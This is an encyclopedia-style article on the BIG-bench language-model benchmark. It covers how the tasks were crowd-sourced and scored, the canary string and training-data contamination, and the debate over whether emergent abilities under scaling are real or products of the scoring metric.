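# BIG-bench, the crowd-sourced Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark for language models

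## How BIG-bench was built and how its tasks are scored

The Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, is a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. More than 400 researchers contributed to BIG-bench and published it in 2022 with results for dozens of models. They wanted to measure what those models could do and help estimate what larger ones would do. Each test, called a "task", has its own examples and scoring rule, and some tasks divide into subtasks.

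### The setting in 2021

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could do simple arithmetic and much else that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Existing tests were poorly suited to such a model. Models had already reached the top of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and researchers had replaced it with a harder set, SuperGLUE. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that BIG-bench's creators also objected that SuperGLUE, the reading test SQuAD2.0 and the school mathematics test GSM8K all focus on narrow skills.

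The project began with a workshop at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. In their announcement, ICLR's *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, the organisers observed that larger models trained on more text kept giving better results. They asked whether this would lead to models that outperform humans on all text-based tasks, or whether there are limits to what scale can do. Scale here means a model's size, which researchers measure by its number of parameters or by the computation used to train it. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is a smaller-scale model than GPT-3. The organisers also asked whether existing benchmarks tested the abilities that people have and large models lack.

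The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if it passes for human. The organisers of BIG-bench wanted to record in more detail which abilities a model has and how each changes with scale.

### From open call to accepted task

The workshop asked contributors to submit tasks, instead of papers, that they believed would measure "uniquely human or particularly challenging capabilities". Teams at Google and OpenAI committed to run the whole set on their best-performing model designs, at sizes from tens of thousands of parameters to hundreds of billions. Anyone with a good idea for a test could submit it to be run on giant models that few academics could afford to train, and the companies got far more ideas than their own staff would have produced.

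Contributors developed the tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, where peers reviewed each submission. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, reviewers used ten criteria, including that a task should make sense to humans, that current models should not already solve it, and that it should be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". Synced's news report *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* adds that tasks had to be novel and cover diverse topics and languages.

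The rule against already solved tasks skews the suite towards tasks that the models of 2021 and 2022 did badly on. Low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of how the reviewers chose the tasks, and an average score over BIG-bench does not represent language ability in general.

Each task comes in one of two formats. The simpler is a data file in JSON, a common format for structured text, that lists inputs, each paired with a target, the correct output. Shared code feeds the inputs to a model and compares its outputs with the targets. The other format is a Python program, which can have the model continue a text and examine the result, or get the probability the model assigns to a given continuation. The program can do this over several rounds, so it can run tasks that don't fit in a fixed list of questions, such as a game or a conversation.

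### A task from prompt to score

The organisers tested models without training them on the tasks. They used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the model's input before the question. To test addition, a two-shot prompt gives two sums with their answers and then a third sum without one. A zero-shot prompt gives only the third sum.

A metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. The strictest is exact string match, which gives 1 if the output equals the target text and 0 otherwise. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates how blunt all-or-nothing scoring is with the sum 100 plus 278, where the answers 376 and −9.34 both score 0 even though the first is nearly right and the second is absurd.

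Multiple-choice tasks differ in that the model need not write anything. One BIG-bench task consists of multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, where a random guess has a 25 percent chance of being right. An invented question in the same style is "Which animal or being carries the god Vishnu?", with the options Garuda, Nandi, Airavata and a mouse. The correct answer is Garuda.

A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text (a "token") given everything before it. The probability of a whole option $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these, or, in logarithms,

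$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The scoring code computes this for all four options and, where a metric needs it, rescales the results so that the four probabilities add to 1. Suppose a model assigns 0.40 to Garuda, 0.30 to Nandi, 0.20 to Airavata and 0.10 to the mouse. The multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so this model gets 1 because Garuda is correct.

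A slightly weaker model that gives 0.34 to Garuda and 0.36 to Nandi, with the rest unchanged, gets a grade of 0. A continuous metric reflects how little the two models differ. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), and lower is better. The first model gets $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.50$ and the second about 0.62. Cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text, also changes only slightly. If that probability falls from 0.40 to 0.34, the loss rises from 0.92 to 1.08.

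The task's score is the average over all its questions. On Hindu mythology, the best model scored around 76 percent, the average human rater roughly 61 percent, and the best rater 100 percent. Blind guessing scores 25 percent, so the model covered 51 of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 68 percent, while the average rater covered 48 percent.

This task may not fit the rule about memorizing the internet. Many web pages state who carries Vishnu, and a model with a large enough training set can learn the answer from them. The reviewers evidently interpreted their criteria somewhat loosely.

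### The models and the human raters

The main results came from GPT-3, Google's PaLM, and BIG-G, a set of models that Google based on its conversational model LaMDA. BIG-G came in a dense version, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, and a sparse version, which uses only some of them at a time. The model sizes spanned six orders of magnitude, according to Synced, and this range made BIG-bench useful for studying scale. The organisers also used the scores at different sizes to compute two summary measures for each task. Linearity measures how reliably performance improves with scale, and breakthroughness measures the extent to which a model learns the task only above some critical scale.

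The public repository preserves the individual results. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues gathered them and counted 51 models in six families, tested with zero, one, two, three or five examples in the prompt. The families overlap, since three are BIG-G and two of those differ only in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The other three are PaLM, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, for which few results exist. After dropping unsuitable tasks, Ye and colleagues kept 56,143 results, about 70 percent of the 79,815 needed to cover every model on every remaining subtask with every number of examples.

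The organisers also gave tasks to human raters, though probably not every task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that a team of relevant experts evaluated them all, both to check the questions and to provide a human baseline. But *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) says that when other researchers later selected BIG-bench Hard, a subset of 23 difficult tasks, they discarded tasks that had no human-rater baseline. That step would have been unnecessary if every task had one. The second account is also more specific.

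The raters, unlike the models, could search the internet while they worked. This should heavily favour the humans on factual tasks, so their average of 61 percent on Hindu mythology is surprisingly low. Presumably many raters did not look up everything they could have. The "average human rater" score in BIG-bench is therefore a rough reference for how people with some relevant skill and a search engine perform with limited effort. A model that exceeds it has not matched what people can do when they try harder. The best rater's score is a better guide to that, and no model of any size beat the best rater on any task.

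### Why the counts differ

Sources disagree about the size of BIG-bench. At its release, Synced reported 204 tasks and 444 authors from 132 institutions. Later accounts, including Quanta Magazine, also give 204 tasks but list 450 authors, most likely because the author list grew between the paper's first version in 2022 and its journal publication in 2023. The organisers called the suite a "living benchmark", accepted new tasks on a rolling basis and wrote of "204 or more", so a total slightly above 204 probably reflects a later state of the repository.

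Much smaller or larger task counts usually have another cause. Ye and colleagues, for example, used 134 tasks after excluding those with fewer than 100 examples and those on which every model scored zero, among others. These tasks contain 313 subtasks, which they call "tasks" in most of their paper.

### What the open design gained and cost

Contributors wrote a more varied set of tasks than a committee at one company probably would have. The subjects include biology, physics, linguistics, software development and social bias. In one task, the model has to find the single move that wins a chess game. In others, it names a film from a row of emojis or takes part in a mock courtroom trial.

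Contributors submitted tasks they found interesting, and these are not a representative sample of what people use language models for. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who specializes in standardized evaluations, said in *Intelligence Testing*, an interview in Asterisk, that comprehensive benchmarks such as BIG-bench are often quite distant from the things developers want to use their systems for. A hospital or a law firm can learn very little from a model's high score at guessing films from emoji. This matters less for studying how different abilities change with scale, because an artificial task can be as informative as a practical one for that purpose.

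A more technical weakness is that some tasks have few examples. If a model gets about half the questions right on a task with 50 examples, the 95 percent margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so two models' scores would have to differ considerably to show with confidence that one model was better. BIG-bench Hard excluded tasks with fewer than 103 examples, but the margin at that threshold is still about 10 points.

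BIG-bench also takes a lot of work to run. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the company's attempt. Installing the software took significant engineering effort. Running all 204 tasks in a reasonable time was hard, and speeding them up would have meant rewriting the code to fit the company's own systems. The engineers found bugs in some of the tasks, notably in BBQ-lite, a cut-down version of a test for social bias, and ended up implementing the full test themselves. To find out which tasks were important, they would have had to run them all and analyse the output at length. Anthropic dropped BIG-bench after this one experiment.

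Some of this trouble came from the mismatch with Anthropic's own infrastructure, and another laboratory might have had an easier time, but the bugs are harder to excuse. Anthropic attributes the difficulty to a "bottom-up" approach in which anyone could submit a task and the organisers did only limited vetting. It contrasts this with HELM, a Stanford project in which experts choose and run the tests. But HELM's uniform prompts did not follow the format Anthropic had used to train its Claude models, which gave a misleading impression of their performance, and results for a new model could take months.

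The organisers expected the full benchmark to be expensive to run, so they also offered BIG-bench Lite, a small subset meant to represent the whole. According to the software site Starlog, Lite has 24 tasks, all in the data-file format, so it leaves out the tasks written as programs. Ye and colleagues tested how accurately a new model family's scores on a subset of tasks predict its scores on the rest. Lite was a suboptimal choice for that purpose, and other subsets did better. It is a reasonable quick check, but models may rank differently on Lite than on all of BIG-bench.

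### The canary string

Because BIG-bench's tasks are public, a company that collects web text to train a model may also collect the questions and answers. The model can then score well by reproducing its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and BIG-bench's organisers tried to prevent it with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that contributors placed in the task files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. The 2024 blog note *Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, on jmason.ie, compares the string to the harmless test file that antivirus developers have agreed to detect. The comparison is apt because both work only if other people choose to follow a convention.

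*Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, another DeepLearning.AI article, points out that the string has a second use. If a model can reproduce it, documents containing it must have gotten into the training data.

The safeguard against training on BIG-bench failed early, with the most prominent model of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench had been "inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI found this during its own contamination check and left BIG-bench out of the reported results. That was honest, but it left a project about extrapolation without an official score for the next large step up from GPT-3, less than a year after BIG-bench appeared.

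jmason.ie quotes results from later tests for leakage on 19 tasks. The base version of GPT-4 (the model before its final training as an assistant) perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of them, including a simple arithmetic task and one on social biases. The tests found no such recall for the other 15. Perfect recall of long passages is strong evidence that the files were in the training data, but it does not show how much this raised the scores.

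Reproducing the string alone is weaker evidence. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online essay, names Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro among the models that have done it. But it also explains that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own markers, and that the string appeared in blog posts about evaluation. A model could have learned it from any of these without training on a BIG-bench question. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes from the string that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Reproducing the string does show that the developer did not remove every document containing it from the training data.

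Google deliberately does not filter by canary string and uses other methods to find benchmark text. The essay considers those methods weaker because they can miss benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to list, or a web page where people work through the answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed because Google's approach looks for the benchmark questions themselves, so it also catches copies from which someone has removed the canary string. Each method can catch text that the other misses, and the commenter would have used both.

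Canary strings would not prevent all contamination even if everyone complied with them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorts contamination into types by the remedy that fails against each, and it lists canary strings, alongside private test sets and encrypted data, as a defence against only one type. A canary string in a task file does nothing about an ordinary web page that states the answer. For that problem, the paper recommends questions whose answer no single source contains, which would rule out the mythology task.

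## How scores changed as models grew

Averaged over all of BIG-bench, larger models scored higher than smaller ones but still well below the human raters. Synced reports that the model families performed similarly, though sparsity helped somewhat. Larger models were also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to their answers came closer to how often those answers were right. A model can become better calibrated and still get most questions wrong, if it assigns suitably low probabilities to its answers.

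In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) compared PaLM with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla on 58 tasks for which all three had results. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better on average than the people who had attempted the same tasks. This is compatible with the poor overall result against human raters, because the 58 tasks are little more than a quarter of the suite, people could still have been ahead on many of them, and the average rater was a modest standard.

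PaLM's average also rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not yet levelled off. But PaLM came in only three sizes, and many different curves could closely fit three results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes and found a fairly smooth rise consistent with an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and then flattens near the maximum score. PaLM's straight line could be the middle of such a curve.

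The average score can rise smoothly as models grow even if the score on every task jumps abruptly. If each of 100 tasks jumped from 0 to 100 percent at a different model size, and those sizes were evenly spread, the average would climb steadily. To study the jumps, the organisers had to look at tasks individually.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

Both of the organisers' summary measures use a task's scores at successive model sizes, $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, from the smallest model to the largest. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formula for breakthroughness as

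$$B = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1} - y_i)^2}}.$$

Breakthroughness is the gap between the best and worst scores divided by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. The gap is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score, and negative if it belongs to a smaller one. The typical change is the square root of the median squared change.

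If five models of increasing size score 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60, the first three steps are 0.01 and the last is 0.57. The median squared step is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, and breakthroughness is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. If the scores are instead 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, every step is 0.15 and breakthroughness is only 4, although the improvement from the smallest model to the largest is the same.

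Linearity has the same numerator, but its denominator uses the mean squared step instead of the median. One huge step raises the mean much more than the median, so the jumping curve has a linearity of only about 2.1, while the even one again gets 4. That is the maximum for five model sizes, because the range can't exceed the number of steps multiplied by the root mean square step. The maximum is 2 for a family with three sizes and 7 for one with eight, so their raw values aren't comparable.

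A more serious weakness of breakthroughness is that it is undefined when most of the steps are exactly zero, because its denominator is then zero. This happens on a 100-question task if the four smaller models get nothing right, whether the largest gets one question right or 90. Such runs of zeros are likely under exact string match, where a weak model can easily fail every question.

Breakthroughness can also mislead on curves that avoid this problem. Scores of 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02 give a value of 20, five times that of the even curve, even though the best model is right only 2 percent of the time. The measure can also miss a large jump. On a four-option task, small models that guess might score 0.25, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.27 before a large model reaches 0.60. The random variation among the small models enlarges the typical step, so breakthroughness is only 5.7. Schaeffer, Miranda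 and Koyejo call the measure the "emergence score" in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) and treat a high value as only suggesting emergence.

Ye and colleagues give factual questions from the Wikidata database and a task called linguistic mappings as examples of tasks with high linearity. A model can learn facts one at a time, which would explain the steady improvement on the Wikidata questions. Their example of high breakthroughness is modified arithmetic, on which small models get almost nothing right.

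Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that the organisers found breakthroughs on about 5 percent of the tasks, or roughly ten. Scores on other tasks rose smoothly or did not rise at all. The article's main example is a task that asks models to name a film from emojis. One of the simplest models answered that the movie was "about a man who is a man who is a man", medium-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly named *Finding Nemo*. When the organisers made the task multiple-choice, accuracy rose more gradually with model size. Whether a task shows a breakthrough can therefore depend on how its contributor set it up.

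Chance in training may also affect the shape of a curve. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count from one number to another, using 250 random seeds at each model size to vary such things as the initial parameters. With the same data and settings, some seeds produced a nearly straight curve and others a sudden jump. These were tiny models on an artificial task, and very large models may vary less. But developers rarely train very large models more than once at each size, so readers can't tell from a typical BIG-bench curve how much of its shape is due to chance.

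### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known interpretation of the jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models do no better than guessing up to some scale and then do much better. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability by extending the curve from smaller models. An ability that grows slowly from nothing also fits their definition, so the test they used in practice is closer to what most people mean by a jump.

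The first example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" was the modified arithmetic task, which tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at about $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ training operations, the amount used for its 13-billion-parameter version. The score of LaMDA, the Google model behind BIG-G, rose sharply at about $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters.

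Wei and colleagues then manually sorted all 210 tasks in their copy of the suite. The counts below come from the lists in their appendix.

| Category | Tasks | Share | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Smoothly improving | 58 | 28% | Wikidata questions, unit conversion |
| Emergent | 67 | 32% | modified arithmetic, word unscrambling, films from emojis |
| Flat (no model better than chance) | 45 | 21% | checkmate in one move, sudoku |
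| Other | 40 | 19% | spelling bee, movie recommendation |

In the last category, 27 tasks had scores above chance that did not depend on scale, and performance on five others got worse with scale. Another six had too few examples or incomplete results, and two were odd cases.

Other accounts of the suite differ greatly from these numbers. Wei and colleagues evidently used a looser criterion than the organisers, and so found more than six times as many emergent tasks as the organisers found breakthroughs. A later article in Quanta Magazine reports that performance improved smoothly on most tasks, but the hand-sorted lists show smooth improvement on little more than a quarter.

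Two co-authors sorted the tasks and agreed on every one they labelled emergent. They acknowledged that "near-random" has no fixed limit and that any rule would involve a subjective choice. The periodic elements task, for example, is on their smooth list, but Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce its curve as a published example of emergence. Arithmetic tasks appear in all four categories. Modified arithmetic is emergent, multistep arithmetic is flat, five versions of "simple arithmetic" count separately as smooth, and a task called just "arithmetic" is an odd case because models had already learned it at a billion parameters.

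Scores on tasks with few examples are noisy. The logical arguments task, which is on the list of emergent tasks, has only 32 examples, so chance could hide early progress or exaggerate a jump.

A more important limitation is the small number of models. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* records the model at which each of the 67 tasks first rose above chance. For 48 of them, this was the largest model in a family: GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, LaMDA with 137 billion or PaLM with 540 billion. The next smaller PaLM has 62 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether an ability first seen in the largest PaLM appeared suddenly or grew steadily over a nearly ninefold increase in size. The lists are good evidence that large models could do many things that smaller ones could not, but weaker evidence that the change was abrupt.

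In one of the 48 tasks, the model has to decide whether a sentence about sports is plausible, for example one in which the American football player Tom Brady makes a layup in the NBA Final. Kim, who describes the task in *1 Year of a Challenging Big-Bench Task*, contributed it in 2021 to test world knowledge and reasoning, and considered it essentially solved a little over a year later.

### Which tasks jumped

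Contributors had labelled their tasks with keywords such as "common sense" and "multilingual", and Wei and colleagues used these to check whether some kinds of task were more prone to emergence. Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest proportions of emergent tasks. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low proportions, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples of emergence were arithmetic problems.

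They concluded that there was no clear trend. The data could hardly have supported a stronger conclusion, since most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks and some had as few as five. For a keyword with five tasks, moving one to another category changes the proportion by 20 percentage points.

Flat curves were more clearly concentrated in certain types of task. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, which is unsurprising for models that work only with text. Flat curves were also common among tasks involving computer code, long inputs or several steps.

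Scores that stayed flat as models grew could still rise at larger sizes. GPT-3 could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test from outside BIG-bench of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

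### When larger models were more biased

Performance got worse with scale on five tasks, four of which test for social bias. According to Synced's summary, the organisers reported that bias often increased with scale in broad or ambiguous contexts, but could decrease in narrow, clear ones.

In an invented example, an ambiguous text mentions a man and a woman outside a garage, and the question is which of them repairs cars for a living. The text does not contain the answer, so a model that picks the man is relying on a stereotype. The clear version adds a sentence stating that the woman is the mechanic. A larger model has probably learned more of the associations in its training text, including stereotypes, and the ambiguous version gives it little else to base an answer on. In the clear version, its better reading comprehension helps it find the stated answer.

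The evidence has some weak points. BBQ-lite is listed among the tasks where scores got worse as models grew, but a version in the data-file format is listed among those that improved smoothly, presumably because the two versions are scored on different things. Anthropic's engineers also found bugs in BBQ-lite. Wei and colleagues report that larger models had so far done better on WinoGender, a separate test of gender bias about occupations.

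Deep Ganguli, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that larger models "abruptly become more biased" on the BBQ test. But when researchers told a model not to rely on stereotypes, its answers became less biased. The BIG-bench organisers likewise found that a suitable prompt could potentially steer bias. Larger models were therefore not bound to be more biased, even in 2022.

### Why size alone does not set the threshold

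The arithmetic results are evidence against a single threshold for all models. Google trained a 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model with almost exactly as much computation as OpenAI used for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3's arithmetic score had already jumped by that point, but LaMDA's had not.

On 14 BIG-bench tasks, including guessing films from emoji, a logic grid puzzle and questions in Persian, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM 62B also used slightly less training computation than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. On three other tasks, even PaLM's smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, was the first model to beat chance. Those three are on the emergent list, but it is hard to call it an effect of scale when a smaller model succeeds where larger ones had failed.

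Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages. They also mention architectural differences, such as how it splits numbers into single digits. PaLM was also trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Nobody has separated these causes, because that would require training many large models that differ in only one respect.

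Changing the training of one model gives more direct evidence. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, trained PaLM further on the same data, but had it fill in missing passages as well as continue texts. For the largest version, this took 0.16 percent more computation. Its score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 on "navigate", one of the flat tasks, and from 69.1 to 86.1 on the sarcasm task "snarks". A few scores fell, including one on English proverbs from 91.2 to 87.5. On some tasks, such as one on checking facts, the ability appeared at 62 or even 8 billion parameters after the extra training, whereas the original PaLM had needed 540 billion.

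How well a model predicts text may be a better guide to its BIG-bench scores than its size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed models during training and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. On 74 BIG-bench tasks, accuracy tracked perplexity regardless of model size. Accuracy on six breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8, while accuracy on 12 linear tasks rose gradually. A perplexity of 8 is not a universal threshold, because perplexities are hard to compare between model families with different training data.

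## Whether the jumps are real and whether they can be predicted

A model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero. BIG-bench's organisers noticed that some jumps disappeared when they used metrics that give partial credit. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues developed this into a general argument that many reported emergent abilities could be products of the metric. They use "emergent" to mean changes that are both sharp and unpredictable.

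### How a metric can produce a jump

Suppose the correct answer is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$. The model gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$, and the expected number of wrong tokens is $5(1-p)$.

| Probability per token | Exact string match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
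| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the model makes 1.5 fewer errors per answer but its exact string match score hardly changes, whereas a rise from 0.80 to 0.95 removes 0.75 errors per answer and more than doubles the score.

To bring in scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. For an answer of $L$ tokens this gives

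$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p(N)^L,$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The power law is only an illustration, and other smooth declines in loss would have a similar effect.

Three-digit addition, a standard example of emergence, fits this account well. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer consisted of three independent tokens, accuracy per token would be the cube root of these figures, or about 22, 43 and 93 percent. It would then rise by roughly 19 points per doubling of model size before the apparent jump and 13 points per doubling during it.

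The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A model that handles carrying correctly will probably get most digits of a sum right, and one that doesn't will get several wrong together. In the extreme case, where all five tokens are right or all five are wrong, exact string match equals $p$ and doesn't bend the curve. The metric therefore explains less of a jump when errors cluster more strongly.

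Small test sets make the flat part of a curve look flatter. If a model has probability $p = 0.3$ of getting each token right, it gets about one five-token answer in 400 right. On a test with 100 questions, it has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero, and a reader may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. The improvement was much steadier on this measure. When they generated more test questions to measure accuracy, even the smallest model scored above chance.

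Berti and colleagues object that the second result appears on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 looks gradual. They are right that such a rise matters to anyone who wants correct sums. But the results include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so they can't show whether the rise was sudden. Berti and colleagues also object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one small error although the answer is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to measure arithmetic accuracy, but it matters less here because the aim was to find out whether the outputs changed gradually.

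The researchers also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. One set of networks reconstructed photographs with steadily falling error. When the researchers instead counted only the reconstructions with an error below a fixed cut-off, the smooth curve became a sharp one. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that metrics created the jumps in BIG-bench.

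### The evidence from BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues computed breakthroughness for BIG-bench's results and found possible emergence under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, they found emergence under only four metrics, and two of these, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because most BIG-bench tasks use these metrics anyway. Ye and colleagues filtered the results for tasks in the data-file format, keeping only those scored by exact string match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum (a measure of overlap with a reference text), and 93 percent of the records remained. Most of the jumps would therefore appear under the common metrics even if the choice of metric made no difference. A better test would compare how often tasks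 jump under each metric.

The count of five metrics also depends on a strict cut-off. According to Berti and colleagues, a case counted as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have a breakthroughness of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues would accept values of 20 or more.

The experiment with LaMDA is more direct, since it changes only the metric and keeps the model's outputs the same. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This is probably because a small gain in the correct option's probability can change the grade from 0 to 1 on many questions at about the same model size, if that option was narrowly behind on all of them. But the experiment covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues point out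 that the task on Swahili and English proverbs did not show emergence under the original metric either.

Chance could also have produced some of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-bench offers about a million combinations of task, metric and model family where a jump could appear. Their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, and most tasks use few of the metrics. But even a few thousand noisy curves would probably include some that look like breakthroughs. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the emergent abilities reported so far are likely to be a mirage, not that language models cannot have any.

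### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already examined the metric in 2022 by plotting LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on six BIG-bench tasks where its score jumped. On the three tasks that require a written answer, models with up to 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, but their loss fell with size, so they were improving in a way the usual score did not show.

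This supports the metric argument, but the same plots contain evidence against it. The loss began to improve faster, forming an "elbow" in the curve, at the same model size where the score began to rise sharply. If the metric alone were responsible, the loss should have continued on its earlier path. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers identified the elbow by looking at the plotted curves and did not measure it.

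On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved together as LaMDA grew, and separated only at the size where accuracy rose substantially. A falling loss on the correct option therefore doesn't show that a model is getting better at choosing it. The model may just be learning what answers to such questions usually look like.

Wei and colleagues also scored three tasks with written answers under every metric that BIG-bench supplied for them, including some that give partial credit, and found a jump each time. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, naming chemical elements and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks that show this pattern. Exact string match therefore can't be the complete explanation, but the choice of metric still could be, because scores on partial-credit metrics can also change sharply.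 In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE-L-Sum fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. Metrics based on overlapping words also give little credit for a number with one wrong digit.

Later experiments outside BIG-bench are stronger evidence for real jumps. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Performance stayed near chance until the training loss dropped below a certain value, then rose abruptly, even when measured with the Brier score, under which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared.

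Gu and colleagues (2025), also covered by Berti and colleagues, found jumps in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each biography thousands of times. Above a critical share or model size, it suddenly began to learn them. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. A small model gains more from learning the web text, and only a larger one has capacity left for the biographies. A gradual increase in model size can therefore produce a real jump in what a model learns.

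### Chance in training

Repeated training runs can help reconcile smooth and sudden change. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalizing well and others failing almost completely. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

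A developer who trains one model at each size gets a single result from one of these clusters each time, and the curve jumps when the results switch from the lower cluster to the upper one. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the metric did not cause them. Success also seemed to require a minimum size. No one-layer model generalized to longer sums, and the successful cluster appeared suddenly at three layers, though most runs still failed until the models were larger.

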